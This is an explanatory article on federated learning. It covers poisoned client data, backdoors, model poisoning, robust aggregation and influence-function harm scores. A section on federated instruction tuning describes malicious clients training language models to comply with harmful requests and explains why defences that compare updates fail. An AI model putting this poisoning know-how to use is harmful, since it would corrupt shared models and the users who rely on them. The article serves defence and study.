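# Poisoned client data in federated learning, and using influence functions to find and remove it

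## What is federated learning, and why is a client's data hard to check?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, without gathering the data in one place. These parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own examples and sends only the resulting change, its update, to a coordinating server. The server combines the updates into a shared global model and sends it back to the clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name and the standard method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted to improve phone software such as keyboards that predict the next word. The best training data for such a keyboard are the things people type on it, but these include passwords and private messages, so there was good reason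 to leave them on the phone.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two settings. In cross-device learning, the clients are phones or other small devices, perhaps billions of them, and the server picks between 50 and 5,000 for each round of training. Google used this for its Gboard keyboard, and Apple for recognising "Hey Siri". In cross-silo learning, the clients are organisations, typically between two and a hundred, and most take part in every round.

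In both settings, only the client can see its data. If some of its examples are mislabeled, or if someone planted them to damage the model, they harm the global model, but nobody else can inspect them.

### One round of training

A model of this kind is a function with a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's prediction is on an example. For image classification, *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) uses the common cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. A probability of 90% means a loss of about 0.1, and 1% means a loss of about 4.6. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each parameter. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly moving every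 parameter a little way against its slope. It works the same way whether or not the label is right, so a wrong label moves the model towards the wrong answer.

Federated averaging, the method of McMahan and colleagues, runs in rounds. Round $t$ goes like this:

1. The server picks a random group of clients, $S_t$.
2. It sends each of them the current parameters, $w_t$.
3. Client $k$, which holds $n_k$ examples, splits them into small batches and takes one gradient step per batch, often passing over its data several times. It ends with its own parameters, $w_{t+1}^k$.
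4. The client sends these back, or equivalently their difference from $w_t$.
5. The server averages what it has received, giving each client a weight in proportion to its number of examples:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

Suppose three clients hold 600, 300 and 100 examples, and their training has moved one particular parameter to 2.0, 1.0 and 5.0. The new global value is 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 5.0 = 2.0. A plain average would have given 2.7, because it gives the smallest client the same weight as the largest. The server has to trust the $n_k$ each client reports, because it can't see the data to count the examples. Some experiments, such as those of Tolpegin and colleagues, weight every participating client equally instead.

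Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks can produce a useful model if the networks start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks to read handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images for 240 steps. The average was a bad model when the two started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same ones, it had a much lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. In federated averaging, all clients likewise start each round from the same parameters, $w_t$.

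Low training loss is a poor sign of quality when the training examples may be wrong. Judging a model or its training data therefore requires a validation set, a set of trusted examples kept out of training, which can be used to measure whether a piece of training data helps or hurts. A method for finding bad data is also judged by its recall, the share of the bad examples that it flags, and its precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Suppose a client holds 1,000 examples, 100 of them mislabelled, and a filter flags 120, of which 80 are mislabelled. The filter's recall is 80% and its precision is 67%. A filter that flagged every example would have 100% recall but 10% precision. Researchers also use "class recall" to describe the model itself, meaning the share of a class's examples that the model labels correctly, such as the share of dog pictures it labels as dogs.

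### When honest clients differ

Much statistical theory assumes that data are independent and identically distributed (IID). Each client's examples would then be a random draw from one common pool, and the loss on them would on average match the loss over all clients' data. Data on phones breaks this assumption because it reflects each owner's habits. McMahan and colleagues define the non-IID setting as one where the loss on a client's own data may be an arbitrarily bad approximation to the overall loss.

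Avent and colleagues list several ways in which clients' data can differ. People write the same letter with a different slant, photographs of kangaroos come from Australia and from zoos, and some clients hold far more data than others. Two clients may also give the same input different labels, for example when judging the mood of a sentence, because taste and regional usage vary. This makes bad labels hard to identify, since a label that is right for one client can look like an error to an outsider.

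Few researchers can experiment on real phones, so they cut up a public dataset and hand the pieces to simulated clients. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, built an adjustable version of this. For each client they draw a list $q$ of class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution whose draws are themselves sets of proportions that add up to one:

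$$q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$$

Here $p$ is the vector of overall class proportions and $\alpha$ is the concentration parameter. Every client's class mix approaches $p$ as $\alpha$ grows, while each client's data approaches a single class as $\alpha$ falls towards zero. With ten equally common classes, a class's share of a client's data averages 10%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points when $\alpha$ is 100 and about 21 points when $\alpha$ is 1.

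Hsu and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and gave 100 clients 500 images each. When five clients trained in each round, each making one pass over its own data, accuracy fell to around 35% as $\alpha$ shrank, compared with 86% for ordinary training on the pooled images. Accuracy stayed above 75% when the server carried over momentum from earlier rounds. None of the clients held deliberately bad examples, so odd updates and a poor global model are weak evidence of an attack.

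The same value of $\alpha$ can mean different amounts of skew in different papers, so comparing experiments requires care. The formula above divides $\alpha$ among the classes, so that each of ten classes gets a tenth of it. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026), which concerns a low-resource way of adapting large models, gives every class the full $\alpha$. With ten classes, its setting of 0.5 is as skewed as a setting of 5 in the notation of Hsu and colleagues. Another method divides each class among the clients, so that the clients also differ in how much data they hold. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, illustrate it with five clients who receive 15%, 52%, 10%, 20% and 3% of one class. Their review found published values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 10,000. It counts 0.5 as moderate skew, while *Rethinking LoRA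 for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* calls it severe. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that a fixed $\alpha$ tends to make training look smoother than it is in real deployments, because it mainly changes the label proportions and omits factors such as clients joining and leaving.

### Hiding the individual update

Data kept on the phone are not entirely private, because an update can reveal them. A keyboard model usually has at least one parameter tied to each word, and the gradient for that parameter is non-zero only if the user has typed the word, so anyone who reads a single update can list the words the user typed. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) observe in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* that the server does not need to read individual updates. Federated averaging needs only two sums over clients: the total number of examples, and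 the total of the updates after each is multiplied by its client's number of examples. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server only those sums.

The main idea is to hide each update with random masks that cancel when the updates are added together. For example, suppose three clients' updates are the single numbers 12, 30 and 7, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100, as hours on a clock do at 12. Each pair of clients secretly agrees on a random number: 45 for clients 1 and 2, 80 for clients 1 and 3, and 33 for clients 2 and 3. The lower-numbered client in each pair adds that number to its update, and the other subtracts it.

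- Client 1 sends 12 + 45 + 80 = 137, which wraps to 37.
- Client 2 sends 30 − 45 + 33 = 18.
- Client 3 sends 7 − 80 − 33 = −106, which wraps to 94.

The server adds 37, 18 and 94 to get 149, then wraps it to 49, which is the true total of 12, 30 and 7. *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) notes that each masked number, on its own, is indistinguishable from a random one.

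Phones lose their connection, and a client that drops out partway through leaves masks that no longer cancel. In Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol, clients therefore give one another encrypted pieces of their secrets, so that the remaining clients can help the server remove the leftover masks. A second mask on each update stops the server from exposing a client by pretending it dropped out. The scheme still works if up to a third of the clients drop out, though rebuilding the masks becomes a major bottleneck with many clients, according to *LightSecAgg* (2021).

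The security analysis of Bonawitz and colleagues assumes that every client follows the protocol honestly. The protocol protects clients from a server that tries to see their individual updates, but it doesn't stop a client from correctly masking a harmful update and sending it in. Masking also makes it impossible for the server to screen incoming models for corruption, according to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020). Avent and colleagues mention partial remedies, such as a cryptographic proof that a hidden update stays below a size limit, but an update below the limit can still be harmful.

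### Mistakes, poisoned examples and altered updates

Most bad data probably comes from honest clients. A user mislabels an example by accidentally tapping "not relevant", or a cheap camera produces blurred images. A bug in the software that prepares the data may invert pixels or run words together. Avent and colleagues point out that an engineer who could see the data would often notice such a bug, but the server cannot detect it directly. Organisations may clean their records before training, but such cleaning is unlikely on phones. *Data Pipeline Challenges of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, a post from the US standards institute NIST, notes that there is often no observable difference between a malicious participant and an honest one with poor data. The British and American prize contests that the post draws on avoided the problem by giving entrants clean data in an agreed format.

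Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) defines it as control over part of the training data, by inserting or modifying examples. Tolpegin and colleagues study an attacker who can change only the examples on the devices they control. The attacker cannot change other clients' data, the loss function, the training code or the server's averaging. Such an attacker needs no expertise, because they can simply relabel every aeroplane as a bird, which is an example of label flipping. A backdoor attack instead teaches the model to err only on inputs that carry a chosen mark.

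In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the update itself and can send any numbers, without training at all. *FLAegis* (2025), a proposed defence, assumes that such attackers can share their own updates with one another but cannot see those of honest clients. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) rates model poisoning as the stronger attack because the attacker can send updates that ordinary local training could not have produced. An altered update can still be hard to spot, because the attacker can keep every number in it within a plausible range.

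Every data-poisoning attack changes the client's update, so Avent and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning. In 2019 they conjectured that model poisoning is provably stronger, but they knew of no formal result. They also note that far more clients may be able to poison data, which requires no tampering with the training software. Some attacks combine the two, such as a method that generates imitations of other clients' examples and then scales up the resulting update. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) classifies this method as data poisoning.

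A search for bad examples can find mislabelled or poisoned ones because they are in the client's dataset, whoever put them there. If a client forges its update instead, its dataset may have no bad examples to find.

### One client, many examples

Suppose a client takes just one gradient step, on all its examples at once. With step size $\eta$ and $\ell(z_i; w_t)$ for the loss on its example $z_i$, its update is

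$$w_{t+1}^k - w_t = -\eta\, \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i=1}^{n_k} \nabla \ell(z_i; w_t)$$

The server receives only the left-hand side, a single list of numbers. Many different sets of examples could have produced the same list, and it doesn't show what each example contributed. Separating the contributions is even harder after several local steps, because the client computes each step's gradient at slightly different parameters.

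A check on updates can therefore accept, shrink or reject a client's update only as a whole. For example, the defence that Tolpegin and colleagues propose blocks clients whose updates differ from the rest. That is reasonable when a client has flipped every label in a class, but it is too coarse for a hospital with 600 scans of which 30 carry the wrong diagnosis, because the server must either keep the 30 or lose the other 570. Under secure aggregation, the server cannot make even that choice, since it sees only the sum of all clients' updates.

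To check examples one at a time, the server needs the individual terms in the sum. Avent and colleagues observe that methods for cleaning poisoned data generally need access to the clients' data or to clean data that resemble them. Influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted for more or less, need that example's gradient, and computing it requires either the example or the client's help. The server can get help more easily from a hospital, which it can identify and which takes part in every round, than from a phone, which may take part only once and which the server cannot contact again. An honest client with careless labels has a reason to run the calculation and act on the result, but a poisoner can run it and falsely report that nothing is wrong.

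## How does poisoned data change the global model, and how much damage does it do?

A poisoned example changes a gradient and therefore one client's update, which the server averages into the global model. For example, a very small model might have one parameter, $w$, that estimates the mean of some numbers. The loss on a number $z$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(z-w)^2$, so the gradient is $w - z$, and gradient descent pulls $w$ towards $z$ more strongly the further apart they are.

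Suppose client A holds {1, 1}, client B also holds {1, 1}, and the global estimate has settled at 1. Someone then adds a 6 to client B's data. The next round goes like this:

1. At $w = 1$ the gradient on each of the 1s is zero. On the 6 it is 1 − 6 = −5.
2. Client B averages the gradient over its three examples and gets −5/3. With a step size of 1 it moves from 1 to 2.67, the mean of {1, 1, 6}, so its update is +1.67. Client A's update is 0.
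3. Client B holds three of the five examples, so the server gives its update a weight of 3/5. The weighted average is 0.6 × 1.67 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.
4. The global estimate moves from 1 to 2.

Now add eight clean clients with two 1s each. Client B holds only three of 21 examples, and the estimate rises to about 1.24 instead of 2. More generally, if every client takes one gradient step on all its data, an example $z$ contributes

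$$-\frac{\eta}{n}\,\nabla \ell(z; w_t)$$

to the change in the global model, where $\eta$ is the step size and $n$ is the number of examples held by all the clients in that round. The size of the client's own dataset cancels out, because the client divides by it and the server multiplies by it. This is dilution: the more clean data there are in the round, the less one bad example matters. With several local steps the formula is only approximate, since the bad example also changes the parameters at which the client computes its later gradients.

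An attacker can offset dilution by adding more bad data. If client B holds 20 copies of the 6, the estimate for the ten clients rises to 3.5, because federated averaging gives more weight to clients with more examples. With equal weights, it would be 1.45. The damage fades once the attacker leaves. If client B misses the next round, the other nine clients bring the estimate back to 1 in that round.

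In a classifier, correctly labeled examples limit the effect of wrong labels on similar examples. If a share $p$ of many nearly identical dog pictures are labeled "cat", the cross-entropy loss on them is lowest when the model gives "cat" a probability of $p$. With 10% of the labels wrong, the model becomes less sure but still answers "dog". The answer is easier to change for a dog that already looked rather like a cat.

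### Label flipping, backdoors and clean-label poisoning

In targeted label flipping, the attacker relabels one class as another and leaves the pictures unchanged. Honest clients hold correctly labelled pictures of the same kind, so their updates counteract the attacker's, and the outcome depends largely on how many clients are malicious and how many are honest.

A backdoor mostly avoids this conflict with honest clients' data. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch in one corner, to some training images and gives them a chosen label, so the network learns to connect the patch with that label. Honest clients have no images with the patch, so none of their examples contradict the connection, although their training may gradually overwrite it. The trigger can also occur naturally. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of cars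 with stripes in the background. The model still does well on ordinary images, so a validation set without the trigger reveals little of the attack, which is also a problem for harm scores.

Clean-label poisoning leaves the labels correct and alters the inputs. For example, an attacker might change a picture of a dog slightly so that a person still sees a dog, but the network represents it much like one particular picture of a cat. Training on the altered picture with its correct label then makes the model more likely to classify that cat picture as a dog. *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) associates this approach with settings where someone certifies the labels, so the attacker can't change them.

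Federated attackers seldom need clean-label poisoning, which leaves the labels correct. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* points out that the victim cannot see the attackers' data, so crude mislabelling is safe for them. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) add that clean-label methods need the global model's parameters during training, and they assume a data poisoner does not have these. Clean-label poisoning makes more sense when the client is an organisation that collects data from other people. A bank, for example, can inspect what its customers submit and remove obvious errors, so a malicious customer would have a reason to keep the labels correct.

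### Why the average hides the damage

The best-known measurements of label flipping in federated learning come from Tolpegin and colleagues, who simulated 50 clients with IID data and ran 200 rounds, with five clients in each. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, the malicious clients relabelled all their dogs as cats. The global model trained without poisoning recognised about 69% of the dogs in the test set. Averaged over ten runs, recall on dogs fell as follows:

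| Malicious clients | 2% | 4% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in recall on dogs (percentage points) | 0 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 |

With 40% malicious clients, the model no longer recognised any dogs. Its overall accuracy had fallen only from 78.3% to 74.4%.

Dogs make up a tenth of the test images, so losing all 69 points of recall on dogs can lower overall accuracy by only 6.9 points. Accuracy actually fell by 3.9 points, so the model must have improved on other classes. Most of that gain probably came from cats, since a model that predicts "cat" more readily identifies more of the real cats. The same thing happened on a smaller scale with 10% malicious clients. In the comparison that covers all the classes, recall on dogs fell by 6.1 points (a little less than in the table above), recall on cats rose by 3.0, and the other eight classes together changed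 by 0.17. Overall accuracy therefore fell by about 0.3 points, which nobody would notice among the much larger swings that honest non-IID clients cause. In a task with 100 equally common classes, an attacker could eliminate recall on a whole class while lowering overall accuracy by no more than one point.

The most vulnerable classes are hard to predict. In most of their comparisons, Tolpegin and colleagues did more damage by relabelling aeroplanes as birds than by relabelling dogs as cats, even though the unpoisoned model mistook 200 dogs for cats and only 16 aeroplanes for birds. A server that monitored only the pairs its model already confuses often could miss the attack.

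The timing of the attack mattered a great deal. When malicious clients took part only in the first 75 rounds, recall recovered soon after they left, and the final model was about as good as an unpoisoned one. When they joined after round 75, the result depended on which clients took part in the last few rounds. Final recall on dogs was 57.5% if the last round included at least one malicious client and 73.1% if it included none. This gap averaged 12 points across the three pairs of CIFAR-10 classes tested, and 24 points on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes.

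With only five clients per round, a single attacker supplies a fifth of the average. When 10% of the clients are malicious, about 58% of rounds have no attacker, and the model can recover in them. When 40% are malicious, attackers outnumber honest clients in about 31% of rounds. This helps explain why the damage grows so steeply, and why the figures don't carry over directly to a system that averages hundreds of phones at a time.

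### How many attackers are realistic?

Bhagoji and colleagues found that a single malicious client failed to cause a targeted error in the global model by poisoning its own data. In their experiment on Fashion-MNIST, ten clients took part in each round, and the one malicious client tried to make the global model misclassify a chosen picture by adding copies of it with the wrong label to its training data. Even 1,000 copies were not enough, which they attribute to the averaging scaling down the malicious client's update.

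A model poisoner can undo the scaling by multiplying the update before sending it. In the ten-client example, client B's update has a weight of 3/21, or one seventh. If client B multiplies it by seven, the global estimate moves to 2.67, the value it would have if B were the only client. Bhagoji and colleagues found that multiplying works less well for an update that comes from ordinary training on poisoned data, because it also enlarges the harmless part of the update and disturbs the rest of the model. They conclude that model poisoning is much more effective than data poisoning. However, *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020), a survey, calls their attacker very restricted, since it has one client, no accomplices and a single target input. Their result is compatible with that of Tolpegin and colleagues, who gave their attacker between one and 25 of the 50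 clients.

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, argue that most research assumes attackers control far too many clients. Earlier work on untargeted attacks, which try to lower accuracy on all inputs, assumed that 20% to 50% of clients were malicious. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with a quarter of them would control 250 million phones. Buying phones costs roughly $25 each, and an attacker who takes over other people's phones instead has to avoid malware scanners and keep up with changes to the app. Anyone with that much access could make money more directly, such as by stealing passwords. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the practical limit at 0.1% of clients for data poisoning, which is still a million phones out of a billion, and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device. These limits are expert judgements based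 on surveys and discussions with practitioners.

With so few attackers, even plain averaging worked fairly well. On CIFAR-10, data poisoning by 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, and model poisoning by 0.01% lowered it to 82.9%. One reason is that the server samples clients at random. If 0.1% of clients are malicious and 50 take part in each round, about 95% of rounds contain no attacker. Another reason is that a phone can process only a limited amount of data in a round. The data-poisoning figure comes from an attack with very large poisoned datasets, and the effect became negligible when Shejwalkar and colleagues limited each malicious client to 100 times the average amount of data. They recommend such a limit as a defence. It works because a client with fewer poisoned examples does less harm, as client B does with one 6 instead of 20.

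Shejwalkar and colleagues consider federated learning between organisations even safer. They regard model poisoning as impractical there because banks and hospitals sign contracts and have professionals to maintain their software. In the researchers' simulations, a small share of malicious customers or patients had no effect on the global model, whether they were spread across all the organisations or concentrated in a few.

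This argument is strong for deliberate attacks on overall accuracy but weaker for backdoors, which Shejwalkar and colleagues note can be inserted by simple label flipping despite advanced defences. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes. Their limits reflect the expense of taking over a client, and careless labelling requires no takeover. If ten hospitals train a model and one of them has been recording a diagnosis under the wrong code, 10% of the clients are mislabelling that class, and no contract prevents it. Honest errors of different kinds do partly cancel, though, while an attacker's all push the model in the same direction.

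### Robust aggregation

Robust aggregation replaces the server's plain average with a rule that limits the influence of unusual updates. Norm clipping, also called norm bounding, limits the length of each update, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If an update $\Delta$ is longer than a threshold $\tau$, the server shrinks it to length $\tau$ and keeps its direction:

$$\Delta \;\rightarrow\; \Delta \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}\right)$$

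With the trimmed mean, the server sorts the clients' values for each parameter separately, drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest, and averages the rest.

Krum compares whole updates. If there are $m$ updates and the server expects up to $f$ of them to be malicious, Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances from its $m - f - 2$ nearest neighbours. It then uses the update with the lowest score and discards the others. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates instead.

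In the example with ten clients, nine updates are 0 and client B's is 1.67. With equal weights, plain averaging moves the estimate by 0.17. Clipping each update at 0.5 reduces this to 0.05. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values gives 0, and so does Krum.

Shejwalkar and colleagues found that norm clipping, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum all kept the loss of accuracy below one point in most settings, even when 1% of clients were malicious. They favour norm clipping because it takes little computation. Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, or about 12.5 million pairs in a round with 5,000 clients.

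All these rules treat unusual updates as suspicious, which is a weakness when honest clients differ. If client B's 6 were a correct measurement from an unusual patient, the trimmed mean and Krum would still remove it. Krum can lower accuracy even when nobody attacks, because it uses a single client's update and discards the rest. On non-IID CIFAR-10, Shejwalkar and colleagues measured 46.9% accuracy with Krum and 86.6% with plain averaging.

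Differences among honest clients also make poisoned updates harder to detect. In *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) simulated 20 clients learning to read the handwritten digits of MNIST, with a quarter of the clients relabelling 5s as 8s. Existing robust rules withstood the attack when the data were IID but failed when they were not. Sameera and colleagues explain that honest updates on non-IID data vary so much that a poisoned one may be no further from the rest than an honest one is.

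### What newer tests add

*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison so far. It tests 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using IID and non-IID data and two training algorithms, for a total of 2,040 settings. For data poisoning, it reports the attack success rate, which is the share of targeted test inputs to which the model gives the attacker's label.

Averaged over all the defences, label flipping succeeded on only 27% of targeted inputs on MNIST and 9% on CIFAR-10, while a simple backdoor succeeded on 73% and 74%. The backdoored models still had an average accuracy of 69.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 71.2% for unattacked models. By contrast, sending random noise as an update, a crude form of model poisoning, cut average accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 50.3%, a drop that any server operator with a few test images would notice.

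The next table lists each aggregation rule's drawbacks and its success against data poisoning. The columns come from different experiments, so only comparisons within a column are exact. Some attacks in the last column also enlarge the update.

| Aggregation rule | Accuracy without an attack, non-IID CIFAR-10 (Shejwalkar and colleagues) | Average success of data-poisoning attacks, MNIST (Zhang and colleagues) |
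|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.6% | 76.7% |
| Norm clipping | 86.6% | 75.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% | 69.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% | 32.5% |
| Krum | 46.9% | 29.1% |

Norm clipping, which protected overall accuracy from a few attackers, did almost nothing here, because a backdoor update can be of ordinary length and clipping doesn't change its direction. The two Krum rules did much better. FLTrust had the best average on MNIST, 18.8%. In FLTrust, the server trains on a small clean dataset of its own and gives more weight to client updates that point in a similar direction to its own update. But Zhang and colleagues found almost no robust defence for non-IID data, against either data or model poisoning. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that results on MNIST, which is an easy test, can overstate how well a method will work elsewhere.

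Every client in this benchmark takes part in every round, so it lacks the random sampling that protects large networks of phones. Its results therefore don't refute the argument about realistic numbers of attackers, but they do show that a defence that protects overall accuracy may give no protection against a backdoor.

Attacks published in 2026 still rely on large numbers of malicious clients. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) address one part of the practical objection, the difficulty of coordinating the attackers. Their model-poisoning attack requires no communication between malicious clients, so malware could carry it out independently on each device. With 20% of clients malicious, it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 22 points under Multi-Krum and 51 points under the trimmed mean, but by only 9 under FLTrust. In a network of a million phones, an attacker would still have to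 infect 200,000 of them to control 20%. Mouri and colleagues also accept that data poisoning has been only minimally effective at lowering overall accuracy.

In *PoiCGAN*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) study targeted data poisoning of models that find defects in factory products. Their attack succeeded far more often than earlier ones and reduced accuracy on the main task by less than 9%. In the basic setting, eight of the 20 clients were malicious, which is hard to imagine among companies that chose one another as partners.

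The sceptics are largely right that data poisoning does little harm to overall accuracy when only a small minority of clients in a large federation have bad labels, and recent attack papers have not shown otherwise. There is much more reason to worry about backdoors, attacks on single classes, and small groups of organisations in which one client makes up a large share of the whole. Finding the bad clients can help a lot in these cases. Sameera and colleagues report that accuracy on the attacked class improved by 43% to 65% after their filter removed malicious and low-quality clients, though the filter has to learn what normal updates look like from early rounds, which they assume are free of attackers.

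### Poisoned instruction tuning

Some federations now train language models through federated instruction tuning, in which clients jointly train an existing model to follow instructions, each using its own pairs of instructions and good responses. A malicious client can add harmful requests paired with responses that comply with them, and so teach the model to comply with requests its developers had trained it to refuse.

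*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) finds that a few clients training on harmful examples can make the global model unsafe. The attack takes little skill because software can generate the examples automatically. Harmful and ordinary examples both train the model to follow the user's instruction and answer in detail, so they produce similar parameters. Defences that compare clients' models therefore mostly fail.

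*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) presents a more optimistic view of inspecting updates. It studies federations in which 20% to 50% of clients are malicious and which use LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model fixed. It proposes a classifier that examines these small updates and filters out the malicious clients. The two papers do not necessarily contradict each other, since a classifier trained to recognise harmful updates may detect differences that a general comparison of models misses. But the classifier needs examples of harmful updates to learn from, and a new kind of poison may not resemble them.

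*Safe-FedLLM* measures safety with a set of harmful requests and usefulness with a general test of instruction-following. A model that has learned to comply with harmful requests may answer ordinary ones as well as before, so the usefulness score alone could easily miss the attack, just as overall accuracy did not show that the model got every dog wrong.

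## How does an influence function score the harm done by one example?

The most direct way to find out whether a training example $z$ does harm is to train the model again without it and check whether the validation loss falls. This is leave-one-out retraining. Write $\hat\theta$ for the parameters that come from training on all $n$ examples, $\hat\theta_{-z}$ for those that come from training without $z$, and $L_{\text{val}}$ for the average loss on the validation set. The quantity of interest is

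$$L_{\text{val}}(\hat\theta_{-z}) - L_{\text{val}}(\hat\theta)$$

If it is negative, the model does better without $z$.

Testing every example this way takes $n$ extra training runs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so at an hour per run, testing them all would take nearly six years. In federated learning, every run would also need the clients to come back and train again. Xue, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Individual Clients in Federated Learning*, rule out retraining even for measuring what each client contributes, which needs only one run per client.

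Retraining is also noisy. Two runs on the same data can end with different parameters because they start from different random values and go through the examples in a different order. This variation can easily hide the effect of one example among thousands. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained the small language model GPT-2 1,000 times to get a reliable benchmark for a single experiment, even though they were removing half the data at a time.

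An influence function estimates the answer from the trained model alone.

### Deriving the harm score

Every example has a weight of $1/n$ in the average training loss. Suppose $z$ gets a little extra weight, $\epsilon$, and training finds the parameters that minimise the new total:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \left[ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i;\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(z;\theta) \right]$$

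Setting $\epsilon$ to $1/n$ counts $z$ twice, and setting it to $-1/n$ removes $z$. An influence function measures how fast the model changes as $\epsilon$ moves slightly away from zero. Assuming that this rate stays constant down to $-1/n$ gives an estimate of how removing $z$ would change the model.

1. At a minimum, the slope is zero for every parameter. The new parameters therefore satisfy

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla\ell(z_i;\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

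2. This is true for every small $\epsilon$, so the left-hand side stays at zero as $\epsilon$ changes, and its derivative is zero too. At $\epsilon = 0$ that gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla^2\ell(z_i;\hat\theta)$$

3. Solving for the change in the parameters gives

$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

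4. By the chain rule, the change in validation loss is the validation gradient times the change in the parameters:

$$h(z) = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

If the harm score $h(z)$ is positive, giving $z$ more weight raises the validation loss. Removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, which changes the validation loss by about $-h(z)/n$.

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It has a row and a column for every parameter, and its entries measure how the slope for one parameter changes when another moves. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) describes it as the resistance of the other training examples. In directions where the training loss curves steeply, moving the parameters would make the model much worse on the other examples, so $z$ has little effect.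 It can move the parameters much further in directions where the loss is flat.

The score also depends on the gradient of $z$, which is larger when the model fits $z$ badly. In logistic regression, a simple classifier, the size of the gradient is proportional to one minus the probability that the model gives to the example's recorded label. If that probability is only 1%, the gradient is about ten times as large as it is for a similar example at 90%. Mislabeled examples therefore tend to get large scores, whether positive or negative.

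### The score on five numbers

In the earlier example of a model that estimates a mean, clients A and B together held {1, 1, 1, 1, 6}. The loss on a number $z$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$. Suppose the validation set is a single trusted number, 1. Training gives the mean, $\hat\theta = 2$, so the validation loss is 0.5.

- The gradient of the validation loss is 2 − 1 = 1.
- The second derivative of the loss is 1 for every number, so $H = 1$ and $H^{-1} = 1$.
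- The gradient on the 6 is 2 − 6 = −4, so its harm score is −1 × 1 × (−4) = +4.
- The gradient on each 1 is 2 − 1 = 1, so its harm score is −1 × 1 × 1 = −1.

The 6 is harmful and the 1s are mildly helpful, as expected. The five scores add up to zero, as they always do at a minimum of the training loss, because the training gradients cancel out there. So unless every score is zero, even a clean dataset has some positive scores, and a positive score alone is not evidence of poisoning.

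The formula predicts that removing the 6 will change the validation loss by −4/5 = −0.8, from 0.5 to −0.3, which is impossible for a squared error. Removing it actually lowers the mean to 1 and the loss to 0, a change of −0.5.

The error comes from two linear approximations. The first gives a parameter of 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 instead of 1, because it doesn't account for the remaining numbers counting for more once the 6 is removed. This makes the predicted improvement too small. The second assumes that the validation loss keeps falling at its initial slope of 1, but the slope shrinks to zero as $\theta$ reaches 1. This makes the predicted improvement too large, and it is the bigger error. Recalculating the validation loss at 1.2 gives 0.02, a change of −0.48, which is very close to the true change.

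The gap between the predicted and true change is unusually wide here because removing the 6 takes the model to the lowest point of the validation curve. If the validation number were 0, the prediction would be −1.6 and the true change −1.5. The 6 ranks as the most harmful number in both cases, and a filter only requires the correct ranking.

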